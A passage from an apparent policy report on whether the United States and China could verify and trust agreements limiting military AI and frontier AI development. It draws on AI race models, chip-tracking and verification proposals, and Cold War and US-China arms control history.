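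| **Hard to tell from civilian versions** | Production of nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites since 1970: almost no limits |

They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on long-range missiles in June 1979, but their talks on anti-satellite weapons were already stalling over which spacecraft counted as weapons. Relations between the two countries were the same for both sets of talks, so they can't explain why one succeeded while the other stalled.

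Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because it is spreading through both armies and economies, and it may be impossible to tell whether a system is for military use without examining its inner workings. Fujimoto and Benz's doubts about checking how a model would behave support this view. If it is right, Washington and Beijing would struggle to agree on limits to military AI even if they were on good terms. That would help to explain why the friendly summits of 2026 produced no such limits.

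A weakness of this forecast is that it extrapolates to AI from technologies such as drones and satellites, without cases that test it directly. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only improve other weapons or serve as components of them, because states have little reason to limit these. They describe AI as an "enabling technology", so much of it might not have qualified for their data.

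They also suggest that states could restrict what others do with a technology instead of what they possess. This would mean rules of conduct, the fourth rung of the ladder of agreements. Such rules need less inspection because a violation is visible in its effects, but it may be detected only after it has done damage.

### Enmity in a race to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) represents hostility as a number in a model where *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, because precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects a team's chance of winning much more than reducing safety does.

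A team receives 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, which ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. When the gain and the cost are equal, no team wants to change its safety further. This gives

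*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, doubling enmity halves safety.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the risk is higher. Say the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by taking fewer precautions than the leader, by a margin of more than Δ. It will prefer to let the leader win if the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/*e*, so a leader with a narrow lead over a bitter rival has to take large risks to stay in front. For two teams and μ = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

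| Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 56% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% |

The difference between the columns complicates the case for the two countries being more open about their AI, because they may take more risks if they learn that the race is close. But the model doesn't cover the exchange of safety methods, which could make precautions easier for both.

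The teams in this model can't sign an agreement, but one can calculate what it would be worth to them. Take two teams with μ = 1 that know neither their own capability nor their rival's. At enmity *e* = 1, each expects 0.25 from the race and would expect 0.5 if both took full precautions. At *e* = 0.5, they take full precautions anyway, so an agreement would add nothing. Higher enmity therefore makes an agreement more valuable, but also more tempting to break. At *e* = 1, a team whose rival is taking full precautions can raise its own payoff from 0.5 to about 0.54 by cutting its safety to 0.82.

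The model by Armstrong and colleagues is very simple. It assumes that every team is equally hostile to every other and that the first to finish wins everything, and it leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Nobody has measured *e*, the model's hostility parameter, for the United States and China. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than the percentages.

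### Is racing the best choice against a careful rival?

A newer model gives more reason for hope. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) starts from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race: the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and states care most about their own survival. It argues that on these assumptions racing is extremely dangerous even for the country in front. A rival might attack before the project is finished, the developers might lose control of the AI, and whoever controlled it could overturn the government at home.

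If they are right, each state would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. That would make the race a trust dilemma, in which a state races only because it expects its rival to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state does better by racing no matter what its rival does.

In the numerical example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. The printed table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone. These two numbers seem to be the wrong way round, because holding back would then always be the better choice and there would be no dilemma. With the numbers swapped, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than one in nine.

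Distrust can still start a race that neither side wants. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% risk that China will build it if America doesn't. It considers a Chinese success as bad as losing control, so it builds. If it thought the risk of China building it was only 5%, it would hold back.

The model's conclusion depends heavily on whether governments are as defensive as it assumes. Katzke and Futerman themselves quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wants democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A government that valued superiority more than mutual restraint would be in a prisoner's dilemma after all, and one that thought its engineers could control superintelligence might be too.

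Katzke and Futerman also think such an agreement would escape the dead zone. A superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which are easy to see, and nobody would yet be using its product. They concede that the project would be harder to see if developers could train such a system with less computing power or spread the work across many sites. It might also look much like work on the next commercial model, because the companies with the largest data centres use them to build those models.

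### When signing pays: an illustration

A simple calculation can combine trust, detection and the size of the stakes. It starts with a state that intends to comply and is deciding whether to sign a limit. If the state doesn't sign, both sides race and it gets *P*. If it signs and its rival complies, it gets *R*, the value of mutual restraint. If the rival cheats and the state finds out in time, it goes back to racing and gets *P*. If it doesn't find out in time, it gets *S*, the value of being cheated.

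Let *p* be the chance that the rival complies and *d* the chance of catching a cheating rival in time. Signing is then worth *pR* + (1 − *p*)[*dP* + (1 − *d*)*S*]. This is more than *P* when

*p*(*R* − *P*) > (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)(*P* − *S*)

The left side is the expected gain from restraint, and the right side is the expected loss from undetected cheating. The numbers below are invented:

| Gain from restraint (*R* − *P*) | Loss if cheated (*P* − *S*) | Chance of catching cheating in time (*d*) | Chance of compliance needed (*p*) |
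|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.2 | above 0.71 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.9 | above 0.23 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.2 | above 0.44 |

With poor detection and a modest gain from restraint, the state must be fairly confident that its rival will comply, but good detection lets it sign even if it thinks the rival will probably cheat. Tripling the gain also reduces the trust it needs, though by less in this example. As *d* approaches 1, the necessary trust falls to zero, which is Coe and Vaynman's point about monitoring.

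By the same calculation, the lower rungs of the ladder need little trust. If a state would gain 2 from an incident channel used in good faith and lose 0.5 from one that is misused, it needs only a 20% chance that the other side will act in good faith, even if it has no way to detect bad faith.

The most important omission is the state's own temptation to cheat. Let *T* be the value of cheating a rival that complies, without being caught in time. If its own chance of being caught is also *d*, the state will comply only when

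*R* − *P* > (1 − *d*)(*T* − *P*)

If successful cheating is worth 6 more than mutual racing and the gain from restraint is 2, the state will comply only when *d* is above about 0.67. At *d* = 0.2, it would cheat even if it were certain its rival was honest. The rival can make the same calculation, so neither has good reason to expect the 71% chance of compliance that signing requires. Better detection therefore makes cheating both less harmful and less likely. A gain of 6 from restraint would keep both honest even at *d* = 0.2.

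Coe and Vaynman include this temptation in their model. A state complies when the reward it would lose, multiplied by its chance of being caught, is at least as large as its expected gain from arming after costs. Their model also covers repeated dealings, which the illustration leaves out.

The illustration also leaves out domestic politics and the case where one side is ahead. If the leading side expects to win the race, it may value racing more than mutual restraint. In that case, *R* − *P* is negative and the leading side won't sign, however much it trusts its rival.

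### Which terms hostility changes

Hostility affects some parts of this calculation much more than others:

- **The chance of compliance (*p*) falls.** A government that thinks its rival wants to harm it will expect more cheating.
- **The loss from being cheated (*P* − *S*) rises.** An unfriendly state is more likely to use a secret advantage for coercion or attack.
- **The gain from restraint (*R* − *P*) probably rises too.** Between hostile states, a race is more likely to lead to war, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues it is also more likely to end in an AI disaster. But the gain shrinks or disappears for a government whose aim is to defeat its rival.
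- **The chance of catching cheating (*d*) changes only in part.** A satellite can see a large data centre equally well whether relations are good or bad. Inspectors can see less when relations are bad, because governments let them into fewer places.

Detection also depends on what a government does with the evidence. If the National Institute for Public Policy is right that Washington prefers to overlook violations, *d* is lower than the quality of American intelligence would suggest.

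Higher stakes alone need not prevent agreement. If hostility doubles both the gain from restraint and the loss from being cheated, the chance of compliance needed in the first row of the table stays at 0.71. If it doubles only the loss, the needed chance rises to 0.83. With good detection, doubling only the loss raises the needed chance from 0.23 to 0.38, so monitoring offsets much of the effect of hostility. The two countries would then have most trouble with limits that depend on inspections, because hostility reduces both their trust in each other and the access for inspectors that could make up for it.

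Trust can also change without relations becoming friendly. Vaynman argues that rivals avoid agreements when each is sure the other would cheat, and become more willing to take the risk when something makes them less sure. A new leader, a change of cabinet or public unrest can have this effect, even if nobody knows whether the rival's policy will improve. In the illustration, *p* might rise from 0.1 to 0.5, which is enough to sign if detection is good (the threshold is 0.23) but not if it is poor (0.71). This fits her claim that distrustful rivals will take the risk only with a high level of monitoring.

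Soviet advisers looked for such signs in Ronald Reagan's domestic troubles, including the Republican losses in the 1986 midterm elections. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty a year later. The Republican losses of November 2026 could give Beijing a similar reason to reconsider what it expects from Washington, but Washington has less reason to reconsider its expectations of Beijing because Xi is still in power.

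## Whether verification can stand in for trust

Better verification reduces the trust a deal needs, but how well anyone can verify an AI agreement depends on what the two countries promise. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on the computing done in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, they expected verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited" over the same period. They chose pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites.

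### Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

The promise that Biden and Xi made in November 2024 is probably the hardest to check. A rival can see little beyond published plans and budgets. American plans already illustrate the difficulty. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2022 Pentagon strategy for linking sensors, forces and commanders in one network, with AI sorting and analysing information for the commanders. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command and control into that network.

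Using AI for warning or advice is compatible with the promise as long as a human still decides. But an inspector who watched an officer give a launch order couldn't tell how much the AI had influenced the decision. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out that tests of AI nuclear advisers go back decades, and that a rule requiring a human in the loop can fail to cover such advisers at all. It proposes a binding ban on AI systems making launch decisions, regardless of human oversight.

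In principle, a state could show inspectors that no AI system is connected in a way that would let it send a launch order. But a rival that learned how launch orders travel might also learn how to block or forge them, and the state could add a connection after the inspectors left. Neither the US nor China is likely to agree to such an inspection.

The lack of verification matters less than it seems to, because the United States would lose little by keeping the promise not to automate launch decisions even if China broke it. A government would disagree only if it thought automation strengthened deterrence, as some strategists do. But a promise nobody can check gives the other side little reassurance.

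### Limiting autonomy in weapons

Whether a drone can attack without a human decision depends largely on its software. Harack and colleagues consider four things that a state might try to prove about such a weapon:

- **The AI cannot fire.** A neutral inspector studies the hardware design and tests examples of the weapon. The state could get round this by having a distant AI send the firing signal, but the weapon would then have to stay in contact, and an enemy could jam the link.
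- **The weapon is not capable of full autonomy.** The inspector confirms that it has too little processing power, memory or electricity.
- **The AI model on board is an approved one.** Inspectors record a fingerprint of the model (a short code calculated from it) when the state loads it, and check the fingerprint later, perhaps even from wreckage.
- **Its use followed the rules.** The weapon keeps a log that the state can't alter undetected, and a neutral body examines it afterwards, possibly years later.

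The first two look technically possible, but inspectors would learn about the weapon's design, and an enemy could use almost any detail to devise countermeasures. The third is vulnerable because a state can load forbidden software after the inspection, which Harack and colleagues call the software update problem. A weapon that accepted only one model would solve this, but armed forces update their software often and would not want to give that up. The equipment for reliable fingerprints doesn't exist yet, and developing it would take several years by an optimistic estimate. Logs need no speculative technology, but the people who read them would learn how the state fights.

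Inspecting the hardware could therefore reveal much of what a country keeps secret and still miss a change of software. The understanding that Bessent described in November 2026, that no major operation should start without a human involved, would be even harder to check. Most of the evidence would be in the records of the headquarters that planned the operation.

### Finding and counting chips

Limits on large training runs are easier to check because developers need thousands of specialised chips to train the most capable models. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking the chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Each government would declare its chips for a register. Inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Other inspectors would monitor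 the factories so that new chips were added to the register.

Chips could also report their own location. Servers in known places would send a signal to a chip and time its reply, which gives the maximum distance the chip could be from each server. This would spare governments many visits, but a state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the reply.

Few companies can make these chips, which helps with verification. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each item on the international control list for nuclear exports has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips.

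Finding the chips that already exist is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal which building it is in. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips, though it was not meant to be complete.

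Koopmanschap and Barten also ask how small a site could be before a satellite would miss it. They measure size in H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit:

| Size of site | Power | What a satellite would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | About 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building |
| 1,000 H100s | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
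| 100 H100s | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The estimate that satellites can detect data centres as small as about 10,000 H100s rests on one open study, whose software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But these figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a state did try to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult.

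As a rough estimate, suppose each chip at such a site performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed. A site with 10,000 chips could then perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations in about two months. Belfield gives the same number of operations for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. The agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The same site would pass the lowest limit in three days, but even 100,000 chips would need nearly ten months to reach the highest. A high limit is therefore much easier to enforce, though it is adequate only if models trained below it aren't dangerous.

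### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who find a data centre still can't tell whether it is breaking the rules. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, permitted and banned computing leave no physical traces to distinguish them. To check the work itself, inspectors would have to look at models, data and code, which are among the things a rival would most like to steal.

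Harack and colleagues propose a way to check the work without handing these over:

1. Both sides inspect the data centre's hardware and then monitor it, so that neither can tamper with it unnoticed.
2. As the data centre works, it produces cryptographic commitments, short codes that tie the operator to particular data without revealing them.
3. The operator later takes the data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
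4. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes and run tests for banned activity.
5. The inspecting side learns the results of the tests but never sees the data.

To save work, the inspecting side could choose a random sample after the operator had committed to everything, so the operator wouldn't know in advance which parts to falsify.

Security features built into the chips could produce the codes, and some leading chips already have such features. But nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so Beijing might not trust a feature designed by Nvidia, and Washington might not trust one designed by Huawei. Separate devices attached to the network that connects the chips could produce the codes instead. These devices can be made with older manufacturing methods, so the two countries could inspect them more easily or even make them together.

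Scher and Thiergart describe a way to account for how a data centre uses its computing power. The data centre keeps a record of its work, and inspectors re-run part of that work on computers that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a banned training run. Re-running everything would take about as much computing as the original work, so inspectors would have to rely on samples.

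A cruder method would reveal much less. Inspectors could check that a data centre's chips are in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer users' questions, but the groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model efficiently. According to Harack and colleagues, hardware arrangements could make a banned training run about a hundred times more expensive. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code, which makes this one of the more promising ideas for two countries that distrust each other, though it would also hamper some legitimate work.

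Rules on research would be harder to check than rules on size. Many AI companies already scan the use of their models for banned activities, and according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), they could probably add AI research to the list fairly easily. Proving to foreign inspectors that the scanning covered everything would be much harder.

### Records and staff

Some checks need no new technology. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes that cloud companies keep usage logs identifying each customer, along with audits of major data centres and surprise inspections of suspicious sites, following the example of the international chemical weapons inspectorate.

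People who know about a violation can also reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, three of which depend on people: protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. The other three are security features in chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. How well the human layers work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. They would work least well against a military project with a small, carefully chosen staff.

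Several imperfect checks can add up to a good one. Suppose each has a 50% chance of catching a violation in time. With one check, and the invented stakes used earlier (a gain of 2 from restraint and a loss of 6 from being cheated), a state would need to be 60% confident that its rival would comply before signing. With three independent checks, a violation would escape only one time in eight, and the state would need to be only 27% confident. But real checks are unlikely to be fully independent, because a state that can keep a site off its electricity records may also be good at choosing staff who won't talk.

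### How soon the methods could be ready

The estimates run from immediately to several years:

| Method | Time needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips | None, given access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower schemes and interviews | Little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| Devices outside the chip | Perhaps several months | Harack and colleagues |
| A secure processor added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
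| Checks at a few key data centres | About one year | Harack and colleagues |
| Stronger checks covering more computing power | One to three years | Harack and colleagues |
| New features inside chips | Several years | Harack and colleagues |

These times assume intense effort, and the shorter ones look optimistic. Harack and colleagues concede that it isn't yet clear whether anyone can build a neutral data centre secure enough for both sides. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, expect that states could evade the technical layers until researchers solve many problems. The costs are also uncertain. Governments might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough, and enforcement costs more as the limit on training falls and more actors can break it.

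### What rivals could safely work on together

The two countries could develop these methods jointly before agreeing on any limit. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined how risky such work would be. They asked whether cooperation might advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, help the rival more than oneself, expose other sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They applied these four criteria to four areas of work:

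| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Allows harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols and good practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Tests of AI models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

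Verification works well because inspectors can often confirm what a state has declared without discovering anything new. The main danger is that one side builds a hidden flaw into the verification tools that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Testing is riskier because techniques that reveal what a model can do may also improve it. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, began as a simple instruction to the model and greatly improved performance on many tasks. Tests of whether a model can help with biological or cyber weapons also draw on secret knowledge.

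These ratings are informed judgements, not measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits of the four areas. The ratings are still useful for judging the 2026 talks. The AI incident channel will need a shared definition of an AI incident, which belongs to the safest area. The exchange on testing that Bessent expects could be almost as safe if each side only describes its procedures, but less safe if they share the tests themselves.

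### Copied software and closed bases

The most serious objection to relying on verification is that software is easy to copy and alter, and that no military will open its most secret sites. A state could train a model legally, copy it to a hidden computer and adapt it there for a banned purpose. Small changes to a model take relatively little computing power, so Harack and colleagues think they are almost impossible to control fully once copies have spread. Checking how people use models is harder still, because even a little use might help someone create a weapon.

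If an agreement exempted military sites, a government could move banned work into them. Harack and colleagues suggest that a military could put computers in sealed containers, which inspectors would check before the military moved them to secret locations, but they acknowledge that researchers have hardly studied this idea.

The usual reply is that large computing sites are hard to hide. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are. Belfield calculated that by 2030 the largest training run might use tens of millions of H100s and 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems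 of verifying AI development would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control had overcome.

This reply is convincing for the largest training runs, but it doesn't help with weapons or nuclear command, where a small computer may be enough. It also weakens as researchers find more efficient methods and ways to spread training over many sites, because an agreement would then have to cover smaller and smaller sites, eventually ones that look like ordinary buildings.

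Verification also depends on political cooperation. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI agreements credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. But the two governments would have to build and guard some of those tools together, and keep admitting each other's inspectors when relations were bad. If China suspended inspections, as it suspended nuclear arms control talks in 2024, American satellites could still find the large data centres but couldn't show what the chips inside were doing.

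## What past agreements between rivals show

The United States and the Soviet Union signed two arms control agreements within a year of nearly going to war over Cuba, and several more in 1972, while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Hostility delayed some agreements and narrowed others, but it is hard to find a case where it clearly prevented one for good. The United States and China have agreed to much less. Since 1998 they have agreed to consult on safety at sea, to follow rules when their ships and aircraft meet, and not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. China has never accepted a limit on its nuclear weapons in an agreement with the United States.

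| Agreement | Relations at signing | Shared danger | Relative strength | Means of checking | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Easing after the Cuban missile crisis | Nuclear war by misunderstanding | US ahead | None needed | Still in use |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Easing after the Cuban missile crisis | Radioactive fallout | US ahead | Each side's own sensors | Largely kept |
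| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Détente, despite the Vietnam War | Collisions between warships | Both had navies worldwide | Crews see violations; yearly reviews | Largely kept |
| SALT I and Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Détente, despite the Vietnam War | Costly arms race, fear of a first strike | Rough parity | Satellites | Mostly kept, apart from one illegal Soviet radar; US left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
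| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Détente, despite the Vietnam War | Disease as a weapon | US had ended its own programme | None | Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| SALT II, 1979 | Worsening | Nuclear arms race | Rough parity | Satellites | Never ratified, but largely observed until 1986 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Improving after a low in 1983 | Nuclear attack in Europe with little warning | Parity overall, but more Soviet missiles of this type | Inspectors and satellites | US accused Russia of cheating and left in 2019 |
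| US-China maritime consultation agreement, 1998 | Recovering after a Taiwan crisis | Accidents at sea | US far ahead | None needed | Meetings held, with interruptions |
| New START, 2010 | Improving | Nuclear arms race | Rough parity | Inspectors and satellites | Limits apparently kept; inspections stopped in 2020 |
| US-China military conduct memoranda, 2014 | Working but strained | Collisions at sea and in the air | US ahead, but China strong near its coast | Crews see violations | Often broken, by American accounts |
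| US-China hacking accord, 2015 | Strained, with US sanctions looming | Small; the losses were mainly American | US ahead | Spy agencies and security firms trace hacks | Theft fell, then revived |

All the limits on numbers of nuclear weapons are between countries with roughly equal arsenals. Relations at the time varied much more.

### From the Cuban crisis to détente

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send, decode and translate. The crisis showed both governments that they needed a faster way to communicate, and eight months later they agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, which cost them almost nothing.

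Distrust between the United States and the Soviet Union narrowed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The two governments had first discussed banning all nuclear tests, but instruments abroad could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Moscow, which suspected inspectors of spying, offered three. They eventually left underground tests out of the treaty and banned only those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's borders. The treaty reduced fallout, but both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

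Hostility delayed the next round of talks, on long-range missiles. In August 1968 President Lyndon Johnson was about to announce them when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and they didn't open until November 1969. The Vietnam War didn't delay the 1972 agreements. American bombs hit Soviet ships in a North Vietnamese port that April, and in May President Richard Nixon had the country's harbours mined. Two weeks later he flew to Moscow and signed SALT I, which froze the number of missile launchers, and the ABM Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles. By then the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles, so neither side could expect to win an arms race easily, and satellites let each side count the other's launchers without its permission.

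The two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement that same week. It set safety rules for warships and aircraft that followed and harassed each other around the world, and officers from both sides met regularly to review the year's incidents. They kept meeting in the early 1980s, when most other military contact had broken down.

### Breakdown and recovery

SALT II is the clearest case of hostility stopping a treaty from taking effect. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and within days Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote. The Senate never ratified the treaty, yet both governments largely kept to its limits until 1986. Each could monitor the other by satellite and knew that breaking the limits would free the other to do the same.

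US-Soviet relations were at their worst in the autumn of 1983. A Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September, killing 269 people. In November, as new American missiles arrived in West Germany, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles. The talks stopped for about 16 months. In January 1985, two months before Mikhail Gorbachev took power, the two governments agreed to resume talks, so a friendlier Soviet leader can't fully explain the decision.

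Reagan and Gorbachev had already held two summits when they signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, so Vaynman's description of it as an agreement "at the height of tension" fits 1983 better. She is more convincing on how little the two sides trusted each other. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room to settle the remaining issues. Vaynman recounts that their top question was how much verification to demand, and that they still disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. The treaty let inspectors into both countries and eliminated 2,692 missiles.

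The Americans also worried about openness. In early 1988, as they prepared for another treaty, Secretary of State George Shultz told colleagues that they would have to weigh the inspections they wanted against the effect those same inspections would have on American security.

Good relations at signing did not stop the Soviet Union from violating the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments signed it in April 1972, when US-Soviet relations were improving, and included no inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed the deaths on contaminated meat until Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. The INF Treaty held up better while inspections continued. They ended in 2001, and the missile that the United States later accused Russia of building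 illegally dates from after that. Two treaties can't prove a rule, and germ weapons are unusually easy to hide, but these cases suggest that inspections matter more to compliance than the state of relations at signing.

### How New START ended

New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, arguing that Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington was openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine. The Kremlin still promised to respect the limits, according to PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*. Washington accused Russia of violating the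 treaty over inspections but never of exceeding the limits, according to The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. The war ended any prospect of inspections, but the limits seem to have held.

New START's limits lapsed while US-Russian relations were improving. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe them for another year. Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Hours later, the Pentagon announced that the two countries would restore the high-level military talks they had suspended in 2021 (The Moscow Times, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that, for the first time since 1972, no treaty caps strategic nuclear weapons.

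American officials mainly attributed their reluctance to relative strength. In a speech the day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, called Russia's lead in short-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not cover, an "intolerable disadvantage". He also wanted any new agreement to address China's growing arsenal (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

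A 2026 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, blames the decline of arms control first on a collapse of trust and political will. Trust did matter, since Washington broke off strategic stability talks with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine, and the two governments lost years in which they could have negotiated a successor. But a lack of trust doesn't explain why the caps outlasted the worst period and ended during a thaw.

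### The US-China agreements

The maritime consultation agreement of January 1998 committed the US and Chinese defence ministries only to meet and discuss safety at sea. They signed it two years after a crisis in which China fired missiles into waters near Taiwan and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. The agreement has no rules for pilots or captains, and it was little help in the 2001 collision near Hainan. Susan Thornton, a retired American diplomat, argues in a commentary for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, that meetings on avoiding incidents had stopped serving their purpose even before worsening relations ended them.

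In one of two memoranda from November 2014, the United States and China each promise to give notice of major military activities. The other sets rules for encounters at sea, which the two militaries extended to aircraft in 2015. Neither is legally binding. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 40 metres of an American one in the South China Sea. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade, and American officials reported fewer after Biden and Xi met that November. If these American figures are right, China followed the rules least when relations were worst and the rules were most needed. Beijing blames American patrols near its coast for the danger.

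The US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea had a better record, perhaps because both navies had ships at risk all over the world. Thornton points out that most, if not all, of the worrying US-China encounters happen close to China or to areas it claims. Safety rules there mainly protect American forces, and China may see some advantage in making their patrols uncomfortable.

In September 2015 Obama and Xi promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of companies to give its own firms an advantage. Washington had been preparing sanctions, so the deal owed more to pressure than to goodwill. The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by 72 groups it linked to China had fallen sharply. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, after American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking and while Xi was tightening control of the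 army, so the accord explains only part of it. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The trade war had started by then, and Washington had justified its tariffs partly by China's theft of technology, so the timing can't show whether bad relations undermined the accord or violations of the accord damaged relations.

### What the statistics add

Studies of many agreements help check conclusions drawn from hand-picked cases. For her doctoral thesis, Vaynman collected all the agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007 to test her claim that leadership changes and public unrest make agreement more likely. She found that both did, after controlling for other influences. As she expected, these upheavals tended to lead bitter rivals to agree on intrusive monitoring and states on better terms to agree on light monitoring.

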